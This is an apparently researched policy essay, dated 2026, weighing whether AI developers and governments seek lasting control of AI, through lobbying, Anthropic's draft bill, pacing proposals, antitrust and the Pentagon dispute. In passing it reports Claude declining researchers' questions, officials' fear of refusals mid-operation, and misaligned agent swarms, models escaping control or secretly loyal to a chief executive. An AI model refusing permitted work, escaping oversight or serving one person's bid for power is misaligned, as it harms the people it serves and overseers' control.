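Federal lobbying records list the bills a company lobbied on but not which side it took, so a company trying to pass a safety bill can file the same entry as one trying to defeat it. They also report spending, which in 2025 was about $3 million each for OpenAI and Anthropic and about $26 million for Meta.

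### Money in a New York primary

Campaign spending at least shows whom donors meant to help. Leading the Future, a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running in the 2026 Democratic primary for Congress. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's safety law for the largest developers. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, and a committee linked to that group spent about $450,000 supporting Bores.

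Leading the Future says it wants one national standard instead of fifty state ones, and someone seeking broad benefit could want that too. But by spending heavily against the sponsor of a state safety law, the group also warns other legislators not to write one. Brockman gave his own money, so his donation is only indirect evidence about OpenAI.

Anthropic's donation fits its public position, but it was little sacrifice. The $20 million was about a thousandth of one per cent of the company's stock-market value in November. A firm might also have backed a candidate who promised new rules because it expected to meet them more easily than its competitors. The donation did not secure Bores' agreement, however. He was among those who criticised a bill Anthropic had drafted when it leaked in October.

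### The bill Anthropic drafted

In June 2026 Amodei called for the government to have legal power to block dangerous AI deployments. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse him of proposing strict rules to lock in Anthropic's dominance. But four months later, critics complained that the text Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices was weaker than they expected.

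Under the draft bill described in BusinessToday's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the government could block a model only if it foreseeably and imminently threatened to kill or severely injure more than 50 people, or to do over $1 billion of damage. The danger would have to come from cyberattacks, biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other agency could act on its own. Developers would have to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and submit to independent evaluators, whom they could pay directly as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports.

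None of the three listed dangers covers an obedient model that helps its owner seize power. If a chief executive trained a model to be secretly loyal to him, the government could not use this authority against it until the model also posed a risk of a large cyberattack or one of the other listed harms.

Shakeel Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that the draft arguably makes it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. He compares it unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, quoted by thezvi in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, calls the draft "pretty reasonable" and prefers its provisions on auditors' access to information. He says it is weaker than the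 FRONTIER Act mainly in its powers to write new rules and order emergency shutdowns, and that someone who took safety seriously might limit those powers for fear that a president would use them against a company he disliked.

The requirement to go to court is therefore hard to interpret, because it both restrains a government that might abuse a shutdown power and protects Anthropic from being shut down. The override of state law is harder to defend. In June Anthropic said that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate", and Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* says the draft contradicts that statement. This is true only if the draft is not a strong federal law, which is what the critics say.

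Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put the company's June proposals into legislative language and did not include everything the company wanted. He promised to revise the part on state laws, according to a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Anyone drafting a bill for a divided Congress has to guess what can pass, so the text shows what Anthropic would have accepted, not necessarily what it preferred. The draft is still informative because mistakes in a bill given privately to lawmakers have more serious consequences than mistakes in an essay, and in this one Anthropic offered to trade away state powers that it had defended in public.

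### The proposal to pace the frontier

Amodei had made his most ambitious request a month before the leak. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), he argued that developers must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what badly aligned agents could do together. He worried that in six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He did not want training to stop, but thought an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger.

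His plan had three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside assessors continuing, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and committed Anthropic to this step at once.
- **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
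- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Altman agreed that frontier development needs to be paced and said OpenAI would accept evaluators on the same terms. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and cited Meta's decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns.

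Musk later qualified his endorsement. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research itself was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. This qualification matters more than his endorsement because developers would keep building stronger systems and have exclusive access to them, whereas Amodei proposed slowing development.

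### Why competitors may not simply agree

Suppose two developers each choose whether to slow down or race. If both slow down, each gets 3, because they avoid accidents and keep their positions. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 when they could have had 3. With a binding agreement to slow down, each would get 3.

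Two petrol stations deciding whether to raise their prices face the same payoffs as two AI developers deciding whether to slow down. Each station would gain if both charged more, but either can win customers by undercutting the other. Competition law bars them from agreeing to raise prices because drivers benefit when they compete. Whether an agreement between AI developers to slow down is similar depends on how it affects people outside the agreement, who would get less capable products for a while but might also be safer.

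Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing and plain agreements to restrict output, as illegal *per se*, meaning that defendants cannot justify them by showing good effects. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. A court could see a pacing agreement, in which competing developers agree to slow the growth of capabilities, as an agreement to restrict output.

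A sincere concern for safety may not help the developers in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Supreme Court held that the body could not defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was unsafe. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who represented poor defendants had refused new cases until Washington, D.C. raised their fees. The Court found the boycott illegal *per se*, even though better pay might have improved their clients' defence.

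How risky an agreement is depends on its terms. Holland & Knight contrast companies that jointly fund safety research and set their own timetables with companies that agree to slow down together. Agreed checkpoints fall between the two. For example, any model that could break into software on its own at a certain rate would have to pass particular alignment tests before its developer trained it further. The riskiest agreements, which are also the most likely to slow development, would directly limit the computing power used in training, how training runs are organised or the use of AI to improve AI.

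The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress passed in 1984 and later extended, gives joint research ventures some relief from antitrust law. Courts must judge a venture under the rule of reason, and members that have notified the government are liable only for actual damages instead of triple damages. But the Act does not make a harmful venture lawful, and its definition of a protected venture generally excludes agreements that restrict what members research on their own. Developers could therefore use it to run a joint safety laboratory, but could hardly use it to stop one another from training the next model.

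Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. In a footnote, he mentioned government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions. Developers could also jointly ask Congress to set a pace for all of them. Courts generally protect such requests, even when they come from competitors, and a pace set by law would not be an agreement between the developers.

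### What the enforcers said

*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had worked on a narrow antitrust exemption for the annual defence bill earlier in the year, before Amodei's essay. By October, AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about an exemption that would let them slow development together, which *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) describes as broad. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes Amodei's own request as narrow. The difference matters because a waiver for discussing specified dangers gives companies far less opportunity to exclude rivals than one that covers the speed of development.

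Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," meaning that the companies wanted a barrier against competitors. His Democratic predecessor, Lina Khan, said that existing laws already covered dangerous or defective products and that AI was not exempt. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, argued that AI firms "do not need to coordinate" to deliver safe products, and that the law does not prohibit legitimate work on safety. Stanley Woodward, who now leads the division, also thought existing law was sufficient, but said any laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting". All four remarks appear in an analysis on Mondaq.

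Officials from rival parties agreed, which makes their doubts harder to dismiss as partisan. But they don't fully answer Amodei. Kanter is right that a company can make its own product safe without consulting a competitor. Amodei worries that a company that takes longer to do this will fall behind one that doesn't, and the first company can't solve that by being more careful. The enforcers also have an interest in the outcome, because an exemption would reduce their authority.

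Woodward pointed to a 2014 statement by the FTC and the Justice Department as the basis for a possible compromise. It said that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks without fear of prosecution. A similar statement could cover dangerous model behaviour, attempted misuse and ways of defending against it. It would be less useful for agreements about release dates or training speed, which are much closer to decisions competitors are supposed to make separately.

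Most of the antitrust specialists polled for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) took this middle position. They opposed an exemption but thought agency guidance would help. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited the engineers' case and warned that if enforcers let safety excuse harm to competition, they would soon face the same argument for other social goals. The Chamber represents businesses and did not attribute answers to individual respondents, so the poll is useful for its arguments but poor evidence of how the profession as a whole divides.

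### The consumers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after the essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the current name of Musk's AI business) in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* accuse the four companies of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They want triple damages and an order for the companies to stop.

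The plaintiffs rely on public statements. Amodei had written in his essay that some coordination would need a waiver. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or for legislation. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat the essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance, and describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They also argue that by asking for a waiver, the companies showed they knew the legal risk.

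The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement. Competitors may lawfully act alike if each decides independently, and a company can take in evaluators without coordinating with anyone. Musk's three words are weak evidence that his company promised anything. The plaintiffs will also need to show that the agreement harmed them, which may be hard because Anthropic and OpenAI both released new flagship models within about two months of the filing. If the companies did agree to limit later training, that would be more serious, but the harm would be harder to see.

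The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they don't need to, since sincere competitors can still break the law. Any verdict will therefore be weak evidence of the companies' motives. The case does give a developer that wants a pacing agreement good reason to avoid discussing one, because guidance from the Justice Department would not bind private plaintiffs. A developer's silence is therefore poor evidence that it prefers to race.

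### Protection from rivals

Sceptics can make a strong case from timing and self-interest. Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao call the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). The companies asked to slow the race when OpenAI and Anthropic dominated the frontier, as Alberto observes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, and the leaders would keep their lead if everyone slowed down together. Training new models is also very expensive, so an agreement to train them less often would save each company money that it must now spend to compete. Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

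The effect on a follower depends on who has to slow down. If a leader is ahead by $\Delta$ points on some measure of capability and both companies improve at a rate $g$, the follower is behind by a time

$$L = \frac{\Delta}{g}.$$

If one company leads another by 5 points and both progress at 15 points a year, the lead is four months. If both halve their speed, the lead grows to eight months, although neither has acted against the other. A pact that slows everyone equally therefore protects the leader. If the pact binds only the leader and halves its speed, the follower catches up in eight months.

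Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* also points to the timing. Anthropic released a new model ten days after the first essay, went public on 19 November, and eleven days later announced that it had delayed its next training run, a delay its prospectus had already disclosed as a risk to investors. Tech Trenches admits that nobody can prove the timing was deliberate. Anthropic releases models and raises money so often that most of its essays will appear close to one or the other.

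### Companies that cannot slow down alone

Amodei's defenders can argue that if a company expects to lose its position each time it waits, it has an honest reason to want its competitors to wait too. The developers had tried to restrain themselves with pledges to pause, but weakened them one after another as their rivals got closer. Amodei says Anthropic also gave up a significant part of a several-month lead by holding Mythos back from general release. An actor seeking broad benefit might want a shared slowdown most, because if it falls behind it can no longer influence how others build the technology.

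The companies' openness counts against the claim that they are forming a cartel. Firms that fix prices usually hide it, while Amodei published his proposal and told the government which parts might be illegal. He also offered outside evaluators access, the step a secretive company would find hardest, without making it depend on an exemption. In his second essay he opposed weakening companies' liability for harm, a change that a firm mainly seeking legal protection would have welcomed.

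Neither explanation shows whether a company's leaders seek lasting control of transformative AI. A firm that wants protection from rivals may only want profits, and a would-be ruler may really be unable to slow down alone, because he too would fear losing control of his agents. If 60% of control-seekers and 50% of benefit-seekers in Amodei's position would have asked for an exemption, his request raises the legislator's estimate that he seeks control only from 30% to about 34%. She can learn more from what the companies do about particular limits.

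### What would favour one explanation

| Observation | Why it would help | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing down without an exemption | A company looking mainly for legal protection would wait for it | OpenAI paused training twice, and Anthropic delayed a training run by at least six weeks |
| Accepting evaluators it did not choose | A company with something to hide would want to pick them | Anthropic agreed on METR itself |
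| Backing rules that spare small entrants | Protection from rivals requires rules that burden them | The framework behind Anthropic's draft exempts smaller developers |
| Accepting limits that bind the leader first | These would narrow its lead | Anthropic adopted a short wait for its own frontier models |
| Slowing development as well as release | Withholding models only from the public widens the company's advantage | Amodei proposes it, and Musk doubts that research will slow |
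| Letting states pass stronger laws | A company seeking lighter rules would want one weak standard | Anthropic's draft would have overridden some state laws, and Amodei now wants a federal minimum |

The delayed training run is the best evidence so far for the second explanation. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic moved the start from November to January at the earliest, and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. That six-week delay is nearly as long as the leading model typically stays ahead. Nobody outside the company can check the original date, as Tech Trenches complains, but a false statement in a prospectus would expose Anthropic to lawsuits, so the delay was probably real. The delay also shows that a company can slow down somewhat on its own, which weakens the claim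 that developers can slow down only by agreement.

Anthropic's other, smaller concession is to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer hopelessly inadequate, and assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits would add up to 84 days, compared with 12 to 18 months under the law Amodei wants. The actual delay would probably be shorter than 84 days, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. Safety research is also exempt, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research.

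Anthropic's record on small companies is more favourable. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly said regulation should reduce the hurdles for young companies away from the frontier. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the June framework would cover a developer of very large models only if its yearly revenue from AI exceeded $500 million or its yearly spending on AI research exceeded $1 billion. A start-up with $50 million would be exempt, but a company trying to overtake Anthropic would probably have to spend more than $1 billion, and would then carry the same costs as a rival that had just raised $81 billion.

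### How independent the evaluators are

Embedded evaluators would supply much of the evidence in that table, so critics have asked how independent they are of the companies that let them in. METR says it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits. This answers the charge that Anthropic pays METR for a good report, but not concerns about friendships, former colleagues or donors. People who work on AI safety often know one another. Anthropic's founders have also promised to give away most of their wealth, some of which could eventually reach organisations that evaluate AI. An evaluator could reassure outsiders by listing its donors and any staff who own shares in a developer or used to work for one.

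METR's access matters at least as much. It worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, beginning a month before Amodei announced his commitment. It concluded that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that around 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. A suspicious reader might think this finding convenient, since it supports Amodei's argument for a speed limit, and cannot check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

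Similarly, thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises the developers for letting evaluators in but says the evaluators have not received full employee-like access, partly because the developers have trade secrets to protect. If 70% of benefit-seekers and 50% of control-seekers would accept an evaluator they chose and whose report they could redact, a company's acceptance lowers the legislator's estimate that it seeks control from 30% to about 23%. A company that let a public body choose the evaluator and decide on the redactions would give her much better evidence.

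### The position in December 2026

In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei set out five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. Tech Trenches notes that he gave no bill text or sponsor for the speed limits. He also wrote that a federal law should mostly be a minimum that states could exceed, which is what Anthropic's critics had wanted in October.

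Congress is moving in the same direction. Democrats won both houses in November and take over in January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it overrides only weaker state laws and requires audits of AI that helps build new models. Obernolte, her Republican co-author, has not agreed to the changes. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds interest in both parties but doubts about what can pass, because a Republican president can still veto bills.

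How Anthropic responds to the rewritten bill will be firmer evidence for observers than an essay. Anthropic has now publicly asked for audits, a speed limit on self-improvement and room for stronger state laws. Trahan's summary of the bill includes some version of the audits and the room for state laws, but not the speed limit. If Anthropic lobbies for her bill and asks her to add the speed limit, it will be supporting a law that limits its own lead. If it quietly works to restore the override of state laws, or a trade group does so on behalf of its competitors, the records will show only that they lobbied on the bill, and outsiders will again have to wait for a leak to learn what they asked for.

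## Governments and political leaders as actors

A state that sought lasting control of transformative AI could be harder to stop than any developer, because it can rewrite laws instead of lobbying against them, and it commands the soldiers and police who enforce them. Outsiders can judge a state by the same tests as a developer: what it demands of AI systems, whom it allows to check its use of them, and what it gives up to keep its commitments.

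### How a ruler could stop needing people

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Tom Davidson argues that industrialisation helped democracy to emerge because countries gained from educated and free citizens. AI could reverse this, since a country whose machines do the work and the fighting would no longer depend on its people in the same way. He points out that more than 200 military coups succeeded in the second half of the twentieth century, mostly outside mature democracies. He also cites Venezuela, which had been a fairly healthy democracy for 40 years before Hugo Chávez won office and began removing the checks on his power.

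Suppose that a president gives an illegal order that ten commanders must carry out, and each has an 80% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is

$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.11.$$

If copies of a single AI system run the ten units instead, they will probably all respond alike, so the chance that all ten obey stays close to 80%. The president could also try the order on a private copy first, whereas sounding out a general might expose the plot. Buying from several suppliers restores some protection. If he needed systems from three suppliers, each with an independent 80% chance of obeying, his chance would fall to about 51%.

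Four kinds of conduct could show that a leader wants this kind of power, but each also has an ordinary explanation.

| Act | What the leader gains | Ordinary reason | What would be harder to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding AI that obeys one office | Forces that will not refuse | A clear chain of command | Orders from that office override the law |
| Blocking scrutiny by legislators or judges | Time to act before anyone objects | Military secrecy | Even opposition legislators with security clearance learn nothing |
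| Punishing suppliers who refuse | Suppliers afraid to set limits | The need for a dependable supplier | Penalties reach far beyond the disputed contract |
| Relying on one supplier | A single system to control | Lower costs, tighter security | The leader picks the supplier for its loyalty |

### The contract between the Pentagon and Anthropic

The first and third of these acts are at issue in a dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations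 and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI weapons kill without human control.

In autumn 2025 the Department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If Anthropic refused, the Department would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the whole government. Hegseth said he might instead obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs.

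Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even non-military business.

### Who should decide what the military may do

The government's first argument is that a president and his defence secretary answer to voters, Congress and the courts, while Amodei answers to none of them for how the country defends itself. A supplier that can forbid a lawful operation has a power over national defence that nobody elected it to hold. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Department's other suppliers would never have such a veto. Someone who approves of Anthropic's two limits might still object if another company forbade the use of its AI to defend an ally that Congress had voted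 to protect.

The government also has a practical argument, since "mass surveillance" and "autonomous" are open to interpretation and a company might insist on its own in the middle of an operation. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative policy group, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier which reserves control over lawful military uses creates too much uncertainty. Anthropic can also train a model to refuse tasks, which the Department could not undo by winning a contract dispute. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), officials feared that people would die if Claude refused to cooperate during active operations. They cited an agency where Claude had declined to answer researchers'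 questions, and a potential operation that Anthropic had said would violate its terms.

Anthropic accepts that the Department makes military decisions. It argues that Claude cannot yet kill reliably without human control, and that, having built and tested the system, it is well placed to know this. It also argues that AI makes possible surveillance that "existing law was not written to address", so a promise to stay within the law would permit things Congress never considered. Suppliers commonly restrict how customers may use their products, and a customer who dislikes the terms can buy elsewhere. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

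The two limits also cover uses of AI that could let a ruler stop needing people. Autonomous weapons replace soldiers who might refuse an order, and mass surveillance helps a leader find opponents before they can organise. Elections and lawsuits may be too slow to stop either, especially if the government keeps the use secret. Anthropic's veto was weak in practice because the company could neither technically enforce the restrictions in the military contract nor see how the Department used Claude.

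Some of the evidence is disputed. Lin found that the refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model instead of the government version. Amodei said Anthropic had never objected to any particular military operation, which is hard to reconcile with the second incident in Steptoe's account.

The disagreement is largely about whether existing law and oversight restrain the executive well enough. People who think they do have good reason to let elected officials use AI in any way the law allows, while those who think the law hasn't kept up with AI have a reason to welcome a supplier's limits, at least as a stopgap. Congress could settle who decides by writing its own limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, which would bind both the Department and every supplier.

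### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had used two different laws to designate Anthropic, and the company challenged the designations in separate courts. On 27 August Lin struck down the first designation, made under a statute about the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a national security system. She ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand.

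Her reasons help in inferring motives from conduct. The government's entire written rationale was a four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. They had since abandoned their main claim, that Anthropic could access Claude once it was running on military systems. Hegseth had proposed treating the company as essential to national security only days before he declared it a danger. Officials kept negotiating with it afterwards and told it "we are very close here". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* reports that earlier, when Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March, she wrote that the Department "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about its chain of command.

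On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The two rulings are compatible, according to the law firm analysis in Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, because the second statute covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", so the Department did not have to show hostile intent. The majority also concluded that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its public advocacy, had prompted the order. Judge Gregory Katsas said the Department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the contract allowed. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions, but thought the law depended on what the company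 did, not why.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the statute does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree, because in three major cases since 2018 the circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive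 Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

In late November, the Department could keep Anthropic out of its supply chain, but Lin's injunction still blocked the wider ban, so other federal agencies could use Claude. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on CNBC on 20 November that the company was "definitely" a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him complaining that Anthropic forbids battlefield management and weapons development. According to Lin's order, the company had offered to drop every restriction except the two limits.

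### What the dispute reveals about each side

Neither court ruled on whether the administration wants unchecked power. The administration's demand for "all lawful uses" is weak evidence that it does, because almost any government would prefer a tool that does everything the law permits. The demand also refers to the law, not to the president personally, and Davidson distinguishes between limits on AI and loyalty to someone. But if the president's own lawyers decide in secret what is lawful, a system that obeys the law as they describe it may differ little from one that obeys him.

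Ending the contract would have revealed nothing either, since any customer may leave a supplier it doesn't trust. The ban on unrelated business between Anthropic and defence contractors is more informative, because the Department did not need it to protect military systems. Suppose 40% of control-seeking leaders and 20% of benefit-seeking leaders would punish a supplier this broadly. The legislator's estimate of the probability that the leader seeks control would then rise from 30% to about 46%. The two rates aren't further apart because a leader of either type might also do this out of anger, or to frighten the other side in a negotiation.

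How the Department treated OpenAI could help explain why it punished Anthropic. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts allow no mass domestic surveillance and no use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If those terms are as strict as Anthropic's, the Department accepted the kind of limits it punished Anthropic for, which would support Lin's finding of retaliation. If they only repeat what the law already forbids, the Department conceded little. Outsiders would need to see the full contracts to know which is true.

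The Pentagon buys from several AI companies, which counts against the idea that it wants a single obedient system. But Hegseth's January order requires all of them to accept the same term, and having five suppliers gives little protection if the government has removed the one that would have refused.

Anthropic's refusal was a real sacrifice. The company gave the court evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The sacrifice is good evidence that its leaders care about something besides revenue, but weaker evidence that they aren't seeking control, because a developer that wanted power over the state might also insist on deciding how the military may use its AI. Amodei's offer to help the Department stop using Anthropic's AI is some evidence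 against that motive, since a company that wanted influence over the military would have tried to keep it as a customer.

### Trump's guardrail and the Super Intelligence Force

Axios reported that within two days of Amodei's September essay on pacing, Trump rejected guardrails on AI, writing that the only one it needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Taken literally, this is close to the kind of statement that should be believed, because it makes the president the only check on AI and leaves nobody to check him. But it may have been a boast in an argument about regulating companies, and a government that declines to regulate developers gives up some power over them. The remark would be stronger evidence of seeking control if Trump also resisted limits on the government's own use of AI, as his officials did in the dispute with Anthropic.

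On 4 October, after AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its name comes from his preferred term for AI, which an executive order now directs agencies to use. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* lists the other members as Ferguson of the FTC, Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton*.

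Presidents often set up task forces of their own appointees, so the choice of members reveals little about Trump's aims, but it does affect how much anyone should rely on the group as a check. Michael is a leading figure in the fight with Anthropic, and Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which helped fund Leading the Future. The task force is supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, but none of them is represented among its named leaders.

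The group has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) says that it will also examine how companies report hacks and other AI incidents. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* quotes Clayton as saying "The risk of not being first is high". Any government might think so, whether it seeks control or broad benefit. The group's recommendations will be better evidence of which it seeks, particularly whether incident reports would go to Congress as well as the White House, and whether any proposed limit would apply to the president's own agencies.

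### China's developers and its talks with Washington

The Chinese state has much firmer control over its AI companies. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require a company to pass a security assessment and register its algorithms before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion. The service's output must also uphold "core socialist values". The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. In November 2020, regulators halted the stock-market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, less than two weeks after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in a speech.

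A Chinese developer that refused the army's terms could hardly turn to the courts as Anthropic did, because China's courts and armed forces both answer to the Communist Party. Nobody outside China has seen such a refusal, but the lack of known cases shows little about what the army asks for, since a company that expected to lose would have given in quietly. By the definition used here, China's leaders seek control of transformative AI at home, because they accept no check that could overrule them.

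That does not settle what they want abroad. Rules that protect the Party's power can also protect the public, and many American safety advocates want their own government to assess models before release. The state has also let Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their strongest models. This is only weak evidence that it does not want exclusive access, because companies that trail their American rivals can win customers by giving models away. The evidence would be stronger if a Chinese developer took the lead and the government still let it publish its weights.

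China's conduct in talks with the United States is ambiguous too. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, Washington announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. Washington said both sides had agreed to the dialogue's name. Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term, but called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its own statement.

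Either government gives up very little by agreeing to talk, whatever its aims. It would give up more by reporting an embarrassing accident that the other side could not have discovered, or by letting foreign experts confirm a claim about a military system. Caroline Zier, a former Pentagon official who now works on national security strategy at OpenAI, advised American negotiators in November to think about what information they could expect in return for what they shared. Her advice is sensible, and Chinese officials have presumably been told the same. But if each government waits for the other to disclose something first, the other's behaviour will fit its worst suspicions.

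### A democratic lead first, shared benefits later

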